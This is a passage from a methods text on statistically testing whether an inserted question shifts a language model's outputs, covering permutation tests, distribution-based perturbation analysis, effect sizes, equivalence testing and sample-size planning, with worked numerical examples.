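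Smaller changes of meaning are harder to notice. One question that Taparia and colleagues paraphrased asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a certain date. One paraphrase asks about a "creation" instead of a musical, which could include other kinds of work. If a model answered that version differently, the cause might be the broader question and not the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

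Nguyen and Ahmad describe a rewording that distorted their results. AceGPT-7B, a model designed for Arabic, sometimes refused to answer the survey question about how important God is, so they first asked about "the role of God" instead. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, the highest of the ten, but it fell to 0.95 when they returned to the original wording. The rewording avoided some refusals, but it made the answers less reliable and hid the fact that the model often refused the original question. They leave the ratio undefined when a model refuses altogether, because treating the missing answers as having no variance would make the model look perfectly stable.

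Researchers can check that paraphrases preserve a question's meaning before using them. Romanou and colleagues had a model judge 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions, concentrating on the four kinds of change most likely to damage the meaning. The model found only five pairs in which the altered question had lost crucial information. Three human experts labelled a smaller set and agreed with the model on 94% of the judgements. The few failures involved words such as "greater than", where splitting a word can obscure the logic.

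They judged that a version kept its meaning if the correct answer stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but an approval decision may have no correct answer. The researcher could instead ask people whether two versions call for the same decision on the same grounds, and whether two versions of the confidence question call for the same rating. A version that passes such a check can still cause errors. On a programming test, some models copied the split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run even when its logic was right.

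Wordings can also be too similar. Versions that differ only by a comma would probably produce nearly identical probe effects, and the small estimate of s_w would make the result look more general than it is. The wordings should differ about as much as the versions other researchers might reasonably use. Reporting the probe effect for each wording next to the average shows whether one version accounts for most of the variation. Researchers should set rules for excluding a wording before the runs begin, since once they have seen the results they could drop whichever version weakens the effect.

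## How is a difference between probed and unprobed outputs tested and its size reported?

Suppose a researcher sends the same request ten times without the confidence question and ten times with it, and the model approves six times and nine times respectively. The researcher needs to know how easily chance could produce this gap of 30 percentage points, and how large the real shift might be. These are separate questions, because a large gap between small samples may be noise, and even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant with enough runs.

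### The permutation test

If the question has no effect, the labels "probed" and "unprobed" are arbitrary, and any other arrangement of them over the same twenty outputs was equally likely. A permutation test uses this fact to work out how large a gap chance produces, without assuming any particular shape for the output distribution:

1. Choose a statistic that measures the gap, such as the absolute difference between the two approval rates, and compute it for the real labels.
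2. Pool the outputs for the item.
3. Reassign the labels at random, ten of each, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 B times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the real one.
5. Compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

There are 184,756 ways to label the twenty outputs, and in 30% of them the two approval rates differ by at least 30 percentage points. The p-value is therefore about 0.30, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so these runs give little evidence that the question had any effect.

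The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, p would be zero whenever no shuffle reached the real value. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that a test using every possible arrangement could never give zero, and that most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1s is exact if, among other conditions, the shuffles all differ and none repeats the real labelling. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), or 0.001 with 999 shuffles.

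The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the probe has no effect, every ordering of the pooled outputs is equally likely. Independent runs of the same model meet this assumption, but probed and unprobed runs collected on different days may not. Outputs for different requests are not exchangeable, so a study with many requests must shuffle labels within each request. If the runs are coupled, the two outputs in a pair share their random numbers, so the researcher should swap labels only within pairs.

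Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran a test of this kind on 100 descriptions of patients. They altered each description, for example by swapping the patient's gender, and drew ten yes-or-no answers to each version. They shuffled the twenty answers within each case 10,000 times and averaged a measure of divergence over the cases. Shuffling changed nothing in cases where all twenty answers agreed, so those cases carried no information. The number of informative cases ranged from 7 to 80, depending on the model, question and alteration.

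### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Approval rates are easy to compare, but many outputs are paragraphs of free text. Rauba and colleagues designed distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA) for such outputs. It works as follows:

1. Draw k outputs without the change under study and k outputs with it.
2. Convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
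3. Compute the cosine similarity of pairs of outputs, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Collect the similarities among unprobed outputs in a set P₀ and those between an unprobed and a probed output in a set P₁. With k = 10, P₀ has 45 values and P₁ has 100.
4. Measure how far the two sets of similarities differ, and call the result ω.
5. Shuffle the 2k outputs between the two conditions, rebuild both sets, recompute ω, and find the p-value as before.

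For step 4 Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 1 when they have no values in common.

Step 5 shuffles the outputs because the similarity scores aren't exchangeable, although shuffling the scores would be simpler. Each output contributes to many scores, so one unusual output shifts all of them together. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that assumed the scores were exchangeable. The later version shuffles outputs to avoid that assumption.

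In the approval example, let the similarity be 1 if two decisions agree and 0 if they don't, and suppose there are 100 outputs per condition and no probe effect. The average of P₀ minus the average of P₁ varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. Shuffling the 14,950 scores as if they were independent gives an estimate of only 0.9 points. A test using the smaller figure would falsely report a significant effect more than half the time.

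### The persona experiment

Rauba and colleagues tried DBPA on role-play instructions. They asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers much the same, and four other roles (a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference) to change them.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly met this expectation. None of their eight tests with medical roles was significant at the 0.05 level, while five of the eight with other roles were. For the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests with medical roles and 6 of 28 with other roles were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust, since medical roles should not have affected their answers. However, a model that can't imitate a comedian will show no shift for that role, so the absence of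 a shift doesn't always indicate robustness.

The individual results are fragile. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts of different lengths, three of the four medical roles had significant effects at 600 tokens, but none did at 500 or 700. Chance seems a more likely explanation than the model reacting to "Act as a nurse" only at that length.

The choice of embedding also changed the conclusion. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, which Rauba and colleagues used for most of their experiments, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. The result also depended on the distance measure. Only two of the eight roles produced significant shifts under the JSD, while all eight did under three versions of the energy distance. The ranking of the roles was more stable, and the child, the comedian and the reviewer produced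 the three largest shifts with each of the alternative embeddings.

These results are compatible, because the instruction to act as a doctor may cause a small change in wording that only some measures detect. But they undermine the claim that medical roles leave the larger models' answers unchanged. A researcher using DBPA should choose the embedding and the distance before the runs begin and check the result with at least one alternative.

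### What a failure to reject leaves open

A large p-value does not show that two output distributions are equal, because there may be too few runs to detect a difference, or the shift may be in something the embedding ignores. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a non-significant result as no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure.

DBPA can also miss a large shift because of how it constructs ω. Suppose the unprobed model approves half the time and the probed model always approves. Two unprobed decisions agree half the time, and so do an unprobed and a probed decision. P₀ and P₁ therefore have the same distribution, and ω tends to zero as the number of runs grows. With five approvals in ten unprobed runs and ten in ten probed runs, the DBPA p-value is about 0.65, while a permutation test on the approval rates gives 0.03. Longer texts have graded similarities,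 so DBPA will rarely miss a shift this completely.

The blind spot exists because DBPA ignores how similar the probed outputs are to each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) includes this information:

MMD² = average similarity within unprobed + average similarity within probed − 2 × average similarity between conditions

If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this equals Σ(p_i − q_i)², which is zero only if every answer has the same probability in both conditions. In the example it is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version to check which model a paid service is really running, by comparing how often the model chooses each tool. It notes that enough samples will reveal any difference in those choices. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies tests of the same family to whole texts.

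### Ways to express the size of a shift

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the shift, so a report should also include an effect size. The table compares several effect sizes for a decision that depends on a single token. The first flip rate is the chance that an unprobed run and an independent probed run give different answers, and the second is the share of greedy answers that change.

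| Approval probability | Difference in points | Shift in log-odds | JSD (base 2) | Flip rate, sampled | Flip rate, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | +5 | +0.25 | 0.0023 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | −5 | −0.25 | 0.0023 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | +5 | +1.84 | 0.0148 | 7% | 0% |
| 0.48 to 0.53 | +5 | +0.20 | 0.0018 | 50% | 100% |

The difference in proportions is the easiest to interpret, because it gives the number of extra approvals per 100 requests. The difference in log-odds gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1, which is useful when rare outcomes matter. For example, raising the approval rate from 0.94 to 0.99 cuts refusals from six in 100 to one.

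The JSD can compare answers with many categories, but it doesn't indicate the direction of a change, as the first two rows show. Reporting it alongside the difference in proportions would reveal effects that cancel out across requests. If the confidence question raised approval on half the requests and lowered it on the rest, the average difference in proportions could be zero while the average JSD was positive.

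The flip rate is the least informative of these measures because it depends heavily on how close the model already was to an even split.

Yang and colleagues also use a signed regression coefficient, which suits a probe with two opposite versions. They code one version as d = +1 and the other as d = −1, and fit

change in log-odds = β × d + error

For activation steering, the two versions could add and subtract the same vector. If both raise approval by the same amount merely because they disturb the model, this shared effect cancels out of β, provided there are equally many runs of each. The confidence question has no opposite, so d would always be 1 and β would be the average change.

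To estimate β for Qwen3-32B, they gave the model short biographies of 4,472 people, asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse, and then repeated the question with the gendered words swapped. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49. This shift rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. Gender swaps flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases of similar size did.

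### A simulation of the metrics

Yang and colleagues ran a simulation to find out which measures detect a shift most reliably. They started from the log-odds that two Llama models gave to "yes" on three medical questions about each of 100 patients. They created a baseline version of each value by adding random noise, and a perturbed version by adding the same kind of noise plus a random shift whose size they controlled. They tested whether each measure found more change in the perturbed versions than in the baseline ones, repeating every setting 1,000 times.

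The JSD reliably detected moderate shifts, as did the one-sided Kullback-Leibler divergence on which it builds, Σ P log(P/Q). The flip rate and two measures of how closely the original and altered answers agree across patients detected them only about 5% of the time, which is the tests' nominal false-alarm rate. On a question where one model answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, the two agreement measures never detected a shift. When there was no shift, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time on average, so excess false alarms do not explain the divergences' higher detection rates.

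Much of that advantage comes from the data rather than the formulas. Yang and colleagues calculated the divergences from exact probabilities but based the other measures on a single yes-or-no answer drawn from each probability. The simulation is therefore good evidence for using next-token probabilities where the service provides them, but it does not show that the JSD would beat a difference in proportions if both used sampled answers. The simulated shifts were also as likely to be positive as negative, so they left no average change for a signed measure to detect. Signed measures would do better with a probe that pushes every item the same way.

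### Reading a distance against its value under no effect

Distances computed from samples are almost never zero, even when the probe does nothing. Two sets of ten outputs from the same 0.70 distribution differ in approval rate by an average of 16.1 points, ignoring the sign. The average is still 16.1 points if the second set comes from the 0.75 distribution instead, so a researcher who reported a "16-point effect" would be describing noise.

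Keeping the sign solves this problem for approval rates, because the signed difference averages 0 in the first case and 5 points in the second. This doesn't work for the JSD, which is never negative. With ten outputs per condition and no probe effect, the JSD estimate averages roughly 0.04, more than fifteen times the confidence question's true JSD of 0.0023.

The same distance can therefore be strong evidence of an effect in one model and no evidence in another. In the persona experiment, the instruction to act as a nurse gave ω = 0.24 in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but the shift was significant only in Gemma. When Yang and colleagues swapped patients' gender and asked whether the patients could manage at home, the average divergences in the two Llama models were almost identical (0.0201 and 0.0192), but only the larger model's shift was significant. Its answers varied less between repeats,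 and its average divergence under shuffling was less than half the smaller model's. The service running a model can also produce differences when the probe has no effect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD between instances of the same model can be quite large, even from a reputable provider.

The average distance across a permutation test's shuffles estimates the distance expected from sampling noise alone. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random numbers, subtracts this average, taken over 999 shuffles, from the observed distance. It also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances to get a z-score. The difference is the better effect size because the z-score grows with the number of runs even if the shift stays the same.

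### These prompts or new ones

A permutation test that shuffles within items shows whether the probe changes outputs on the prompts in the study. It doesn't show whether the same change would appear on new prompts, because every shuffle uses the same items and wordings. In the earlier design with 50 requests, five wordings and ten repeats, a measured shift of 5 points has a p-value of about 0.0001 if the standard error reflects only sampling noise (1.3 points), but about 0.09 if it also includes the variance components for items and wordings (2.9 points). The data are therefore very strong evidence that the question shifts approval on these prompts, but they leave open whether it does so on average across prompts of this kind.

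A researcher can extend the permutation test to new requests by swapping the probed and unprobed labels on either all of a request's outputs or none of them. This tests whether the average effect over similar requests is zero, provided that the effects would be symmetrical around zero if their average were zero. The result still doesn't extend to new wordings.

A bootstrap interval can account for variation across both requests and wordings. The researcher draws 50 requests at random from the 50 in the study, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and draws five wordings in the same way. The researcher then recomputes the average shift from the chosen combinations and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

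Each draw must keep the probed and unprobed outputs of a request together. Yang and colleagues note that drawing the two conditions separately would discard the pairing and make the interval too wide. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) similarly resamples whole puzzles, with all the comparisons that belong to each. The individual outputs don't need to be resampled as well, because the differences between items already include the outputs' sampling noise.

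In the example, resampling only the requests would give an interval of about 1.3 to 8.7 points. Resampling the wordings too should widen it to about the earlier −0.7 to 10.7. The bootstrap is unreliable with only five wordings, because on average it recovers four-fifths of the variance due to wordings, and a single draw may include an unusual wording three times or not at all.

Reports should state which sources of variation an interval covers. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is a good example. Its models produced one answer per case, using greedy decoding, and the paper states that its intervals reflect the choice of cases and the scoring, but not randomness in generation or sensitivity to paraphrase.

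### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a researcher tests whether the confidence question affects each of 20 separate outcomes, using the 0.05 level. If it affects none of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Trying several embeddings, distances or temperatures and reporting the most striking result also raises the chance of a false alarm, even if the report mentions only one test.

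The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's method controls the same risk but rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.016, 0.030 and 0.200, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.01. Under Holm's method, the second and third are also significant because their thresholds are 0.0125 and 0.0167.

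Rauba and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni correction when a study tests several changes, but they report uncorrected p-values for their persona experiment. Of the 72 tests, 18 had p-values below 0.05. About 3.6 would by chance if no role had any effect, so some of the shifts are almost certainly real. But the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0007, and at most two results could meet it, both for the comedian role.

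A stricter threshold also requires more shuffles. The smallest possible p-value can't exceed the threshold, so 72 tests need at least 1,439 shuffles each. Leaving out the added 1s is especially harmful here, because a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) makes this mistake by taking the plain share of 500 shuffles that reach the observed distance, so it can return exactly zero.

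### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers sometimes want to show that a probe is harmless, for instance to ask for confidence ratings without disturbing the behaviour under study. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, because it may mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

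An equivalence test can directly support the claim that the probe has no meaningful effect. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that the effect is at or above the upper margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower margin. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 0.05 level, the data rule out any effect as large as the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins.

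Suppose the confidence question shifts approval by an estimated 0.5 points in a second model, and the researcher has set a margin of 5 points. With the design that had a standard error of 2.9 points, the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 5.3 and the test fails. With 25 wordings and a standard error of 2.1, it runs from −3.0 to 4.0 and the test succeeds. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the second supports the claim that the question is harmless by the 5-point standard.

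The strength of an equivalence claim depends on its margin, the size below which a difference is treated as negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found that all twelve models it tested did equally well in both languages. Four of the twelve also showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, which is consistent with that finding because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. But with a 10-point margin, the five-point effect of the confidence question would probably count as no effect, so a probe study would need a smaller margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its 5-point margin by noting that the gaps between its better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough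 for almost any probe to appear to have no effect.

Two sets of outputs can be equivalent on average even when individual answers differ. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calls the total of these changes churn and recommends reporting it beside the average difference. A probe could also change which requests the model approves without changing the approval rate. If the answers are sampled, though, part of the churn would be noise.

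Churn also determines how many items an equivalence test needs. If d is the share of items whose result changes and m is the margin, Singh gives the number as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

For a margin of 2 points and the churn in this comparison, the formula requires 2,730 items, almost three times as many as the study used. Singh intends it to give an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, but the chance is only about 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,780 items.

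## How many samples does it take to detect a small shift?

Halving the size of a shift quadruples the number of outputs needed to detect it. For a single request, reliably showing that the confidence question raises approval from 0.70 to 0.75 takes about 1,250 outputs in each condition. If the question raised approval only to 0.71, detecting the shift would take about 32,600 in each condition.

### Error rates and the minimum detectable effect

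The false-positive rate, α, is the probability that a test reports a shift when the probe has no effect. Researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a shift of a stated size when it exists. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a shift of that size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true shift that a design detects with the chosen power.

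A short calculation connects these quantities. Let s be the standard error of the estimated shift and δ the true shift. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96s from zero. Estimates scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84s. Power therefore reaches 80% when

δ − 0.84s = 1.96s, which gives δ = 2.80s

The minimum detectable effect is thus 2.8 standard errors. None of the 5,000-run designs compared earlier could reliably detect the confidence question's five-point effect. The design with 50 requests, five wordings and ten repeats had a standard error of 2.9 points, so its minimum detectable effect is 8.2 points. For the best design, with 100 requests, 25 wordings and one repeat, the minimum is 5.3 points.

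### Sample size for one request

If the researcher only wants to know about one request in one wording, sampling noise is the only source of error. With n independent outputs per condition and approval probabilities p₁ and p₂,

s² = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

Substituting this into δ = 2.80s and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

For 0.70 and 0.75, this is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250. Other shifts need very different numbers:

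| Approval probability | Shift in points | Outputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 10 | 290 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 5 | 1,250 |
| 0.70 to 0.72 | 2 | 8,080 |
| 0.70 to 0.71 | 1 | 32,600 |
| 0.48 to 0.53 | 5 | 1,570 |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | 5 | 210 |

The last two rows show that the starting approval rate matters too. A model that nearly always approves gives less variable answers, so the same five-point shift is easier to detect.

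Ideal coupled sampling, as calculated earlier, cuts the variance of a paired difference from 0.3975 to 0.0475, so the formula gives about 150 pairs instead of 1,250 outputs per condition. But the normal approximation is rough here, because only seven or eight of the 150 pairs would differ. An exact sign test, which counts how many differing pairs go each way, needs at least six differing pairs that all go the same way to reach p < 0.05. With 150 pairs this happens 77% of the time, and 157 pairs raise the power to 80%. In practice, paired texts diverge before the decision, so most studies will need a number between the coupled and independent figures.

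### What a small study does to the estimate

With only 100 outputs per condition, the standard error is 6.3 points and the power is about 12%, so the study will probably miss the true shift of five points. If it does find a significant increase, its estimate will be at least about 2.5 times the true shift, because only an estimate of 12.4 points or more can be significant.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give names and formulas to this problem. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of an effect's size, which they measure by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. Their formulas give the following results for the true shift from 0.70 to 0.75:

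| Outputs per condition | Power | Smallest significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7% | 24.7 | 6.0 | 14% |
| 100 | 12% | 12.4 | 3.1 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 28% | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 625 | 51% | 4.9 | 1.4 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,250 | 80% | 3.5 | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |

At 28% power, statistically significant estimates already exaggerate the shift seriously, but they don't often have the wrong sign. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power and wrong signs below about 10%.

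Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else. The eight-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But known influences mostly change the sex ratio of births by about one point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and overstate the effect 25-fold on average. A sample of nearly 3,000 people was far too small for an effect of that size.

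Publishing only significant results can exaggerate a probe's effect. If twenty researchers each test a probe whose true effect is a five-point shift, with 100 outputs per condition, two or three will get a significant result. If only those researchers publish, the published shift will be about 15 points, and anyone who repeats the experiment with a larger sample will find a much smaller one.

Some methodologists doubt that Type S and Type M errors are the best tools for planning. In the blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) calls Type S errors incoherent because calculating them assumes the effect is not exactly zero. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens co-wrote, argues that researchers should test against a minimum effect instead of zero and report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant. Gelman replies below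 the blog post that researchers should do a design analysis before any study, and that calculating sign and magnitude errors is more useful than calculating power alone.

Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates estimates, so their disagreement matters little when planning a probe study. Lakens's point about zero partly applies here, since an inserted question almost certainly moves the probabilities a little. But testing against a minimum effect requires many outputs. Showing that the confidence question raises approval by more than two points, when the true increase is five, takes about 2,700 outputs per condition in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

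### More questions or more repeats

A study of many requests has to allow for differences between the requests as well as for sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted power formulas for this to language models from a 2010 working paper on experimental design by the economists List, Sadoff and Wagner. Low power was already a problem in the field. Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tests, were too small to distinguish the improvements that researchers reported on them (cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

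Miller gives the number of questions needed to compare models A and B as

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of repeated answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. If ω² is 1/9 and there is no sampling noise, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests new tests should have at least 1,000.

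In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, ω² is again 1/9, and each model's answers have a variance of 1/6. Drawing ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because more answers per question don't reduce ω².

For a probe, A and B become the probed and unprobed runs, and ω² becomes the variance of the probe effect across requests. With the values assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.10 across requests and a variance of 0.20 among repeats), detecting a five-point shift at one wording takes:

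| Repeats per condition | Requests | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,288 | 2,576 |
| 10 | 157 | 3,140 |
| 40 | 63 | 5,040 |
| Unlimited | 32 | – |

Adding new requests increases power more per run than repeating existing ones, but a researcher with only 63 suitable requests can reach the same power by repeating them. With fewer than 32 requests, no number of repeats is enough.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to split the total noise into prediction noise, which is the variation among repeated answers to a question, and data noise, which is the variation due to the choice of questions. Across more than 100,000 pairs of real models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when both models answer the same questions, so averaging repeated answers can greatly increase statistical power.

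HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, illustrates the gain. For two models that each solve about half the problems, Wang gives these approximate figures in percentage points:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired by problem, one answer | 4 | 8 |
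| Paired by problem, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

A true difference equal to the significance threshold in the last column would be significant only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 16 points in the top row and 3 to 6 points in the bottom row.

Wang also compares two training runs that began from the same model, using the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, a paired comparison gives a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) raises the z-score to 3.5. If the difference stays the same, averaging five independent results can raise a z-score by at most a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The observed factor of 2.1 suggests that almost all the noise here was prediction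 noise. However, the five checkpoints are slightly different models, so this example doesn't directly measure the effect of sampling one model five times.

These numbers don't apply directly to probes because they come from comparisons between different models or training runs. The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on how much the difference varies from question to question. A short inserted question might shift every request by a similar amount, in which case repeats would help even more, or it might affect a few requests strongly and leave the rest unchanged. Wang's data also come only from tests with right and wrong answers.

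Lowering the temperature reduces prediction noise, but Miller explains that it can also increase the variance between questions. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance among repeats is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every probability into 0 or 1, which removes the variance among repeats but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern in CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

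### Running a pilot

Planning a study takes five steps: running a pilot, estimating the variance components, choosing the smallest shift that matters, dividing the budget and setting the stopping rule. The pilot comes first because the formulas need variances that the researcher doesn't yet know.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how scores changed when models revised their own harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Across 27 independent lines of revision, the changes had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 6.4 points. If a single score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about four points, unlimited repeats of each measurement would lower the minimum detectable effect only to about 5.9 points. With a standard deviation of eight points, they would lower it to about 2.1. The study treats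 these figures as planning approximations because it had measured the run-to-run variation of only one harness.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's (2018) recommendation to use at least 20 pilot runs when estimating a variance, and warns that a small pilot can make an inadequate design look adequate. Even with 20 runs, if the values are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate, so the required sample size is uncertain by the same factors.

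In a probe study, 20 runs of one request in one wording would measure only the sampling noise, which can already be calculated from the approval rate. The pilot needs several requests and wordings, with and without the probe, and at least two repeats of each combination. Messing piloted the MMLU study on 30 of its 200 questions. In Messing's simulations under default assumptions, the estimated components identified the most useful design change every time.

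A researcher can measure repeat noise by running the whole study several times, calculating the variance separately for each question, and averaging the results. Wang points out that this uses the data far better than taking the variance of the runs' average scores, as Tonneau and colleagues did with five runs of GPT-5.2. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times smaller with the per-question method. This method works only if each question has its own random numbers.

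The correction for leftover sampling noise, described earlier, is just as important. Wang tested it on MATH500 by estimating data noise from five answers per question. Without the correction, the relative error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions doesn't remove a bias present in each one.

The plan should not use the pilot's estimate of the shift. Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary estimates are noisy and that the ones that attract attention are usually too large. Suppose the real shift is five points, but a pilot with 100 outputs per condition finds a barely significant shift of 12.4 points. A researcher who plans around the pilot's figure will draw about 180 outputs per condition, which gives only 19% power to detect the real shift.

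### Choosing the smallest shift that matters

The target should come from the study's purpose. If the confidence question is part of a monitoring system for a deployed model, the researcher could ask how many extra approvals per 100 requests would make the system unacceptable. Choosing the target early also helps avoid wasting runs on a study large enough to detect a difference that nobody would act on, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out.

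Gelman and Carlin object that the smallest important effect may be larger than any plausible one. A study designed to detect a five-point shift will usually miss a one-point shift, and the few significant results it does produce will overestimate the shift's size. It is therefore worth calculating how the design would perform under smaller shifts too, but five points can still be a reasonable target if a one-point shift wouldn't change the decision.

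### Dividing the budget

Suppose the pilot confirms the earlier values, with standard deviations of 0.10 across requests and 0.05 across wordings and a variance of 0.20 among repeats. Detecting a five-point shift with 80% power then requires a standard error of at most 1.79 points (5/2.8). Five wordings are too few, because they alone contribute 2.2 points to the standard error, however many requests and repeats the researcher adds. A design with 120 requests, 25 wordings and one run of each combination per condition has a standard error of 1.78 points and takes 6,000 runs.

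This design has almost no margin for error. If the true standard deviation across wordings is 0.10, it detects only shifts of seven points or more, and the researcher would need about 60 wordings to detect a five-point shift. If the true shift is one point, the design detects it in 9% of studies, and the statistically significant estimates are about four times too large on average.

Counting related outputs as independent samples can make a study look much more powerful than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing power calculations on clusters of related outputs instead of the raw count. It also recommends taking the variances from language model outputs, because models often give less varied answers than people do. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking models to recommend brands, makes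 a similar point about repeated queries and reports that the US standards institute NIST recommends calculating power by simulation.

If the design is too complicated for a formula, for instance because each request has its own wordings or some runs will fail, the researcher can estimate power by simulation. They generate artificial approvals and refusals from a mixed model with the pilot's variances and an assumed shift of five points, then analyse them exactly as they plan to analyse the real data. The power is the share of significant results over a thousand or more repetitions. Repeating the simulation with a shift of zero gives the false-positive rate, which exposes mistakes such as leaving the wordings out of the standard error.

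### Setting the stopping rule

The simplest rule is to draw a fixed number of outputs and test once. Many researchers instead check the results as they arrive and stop when p < 0.05, but each check is another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

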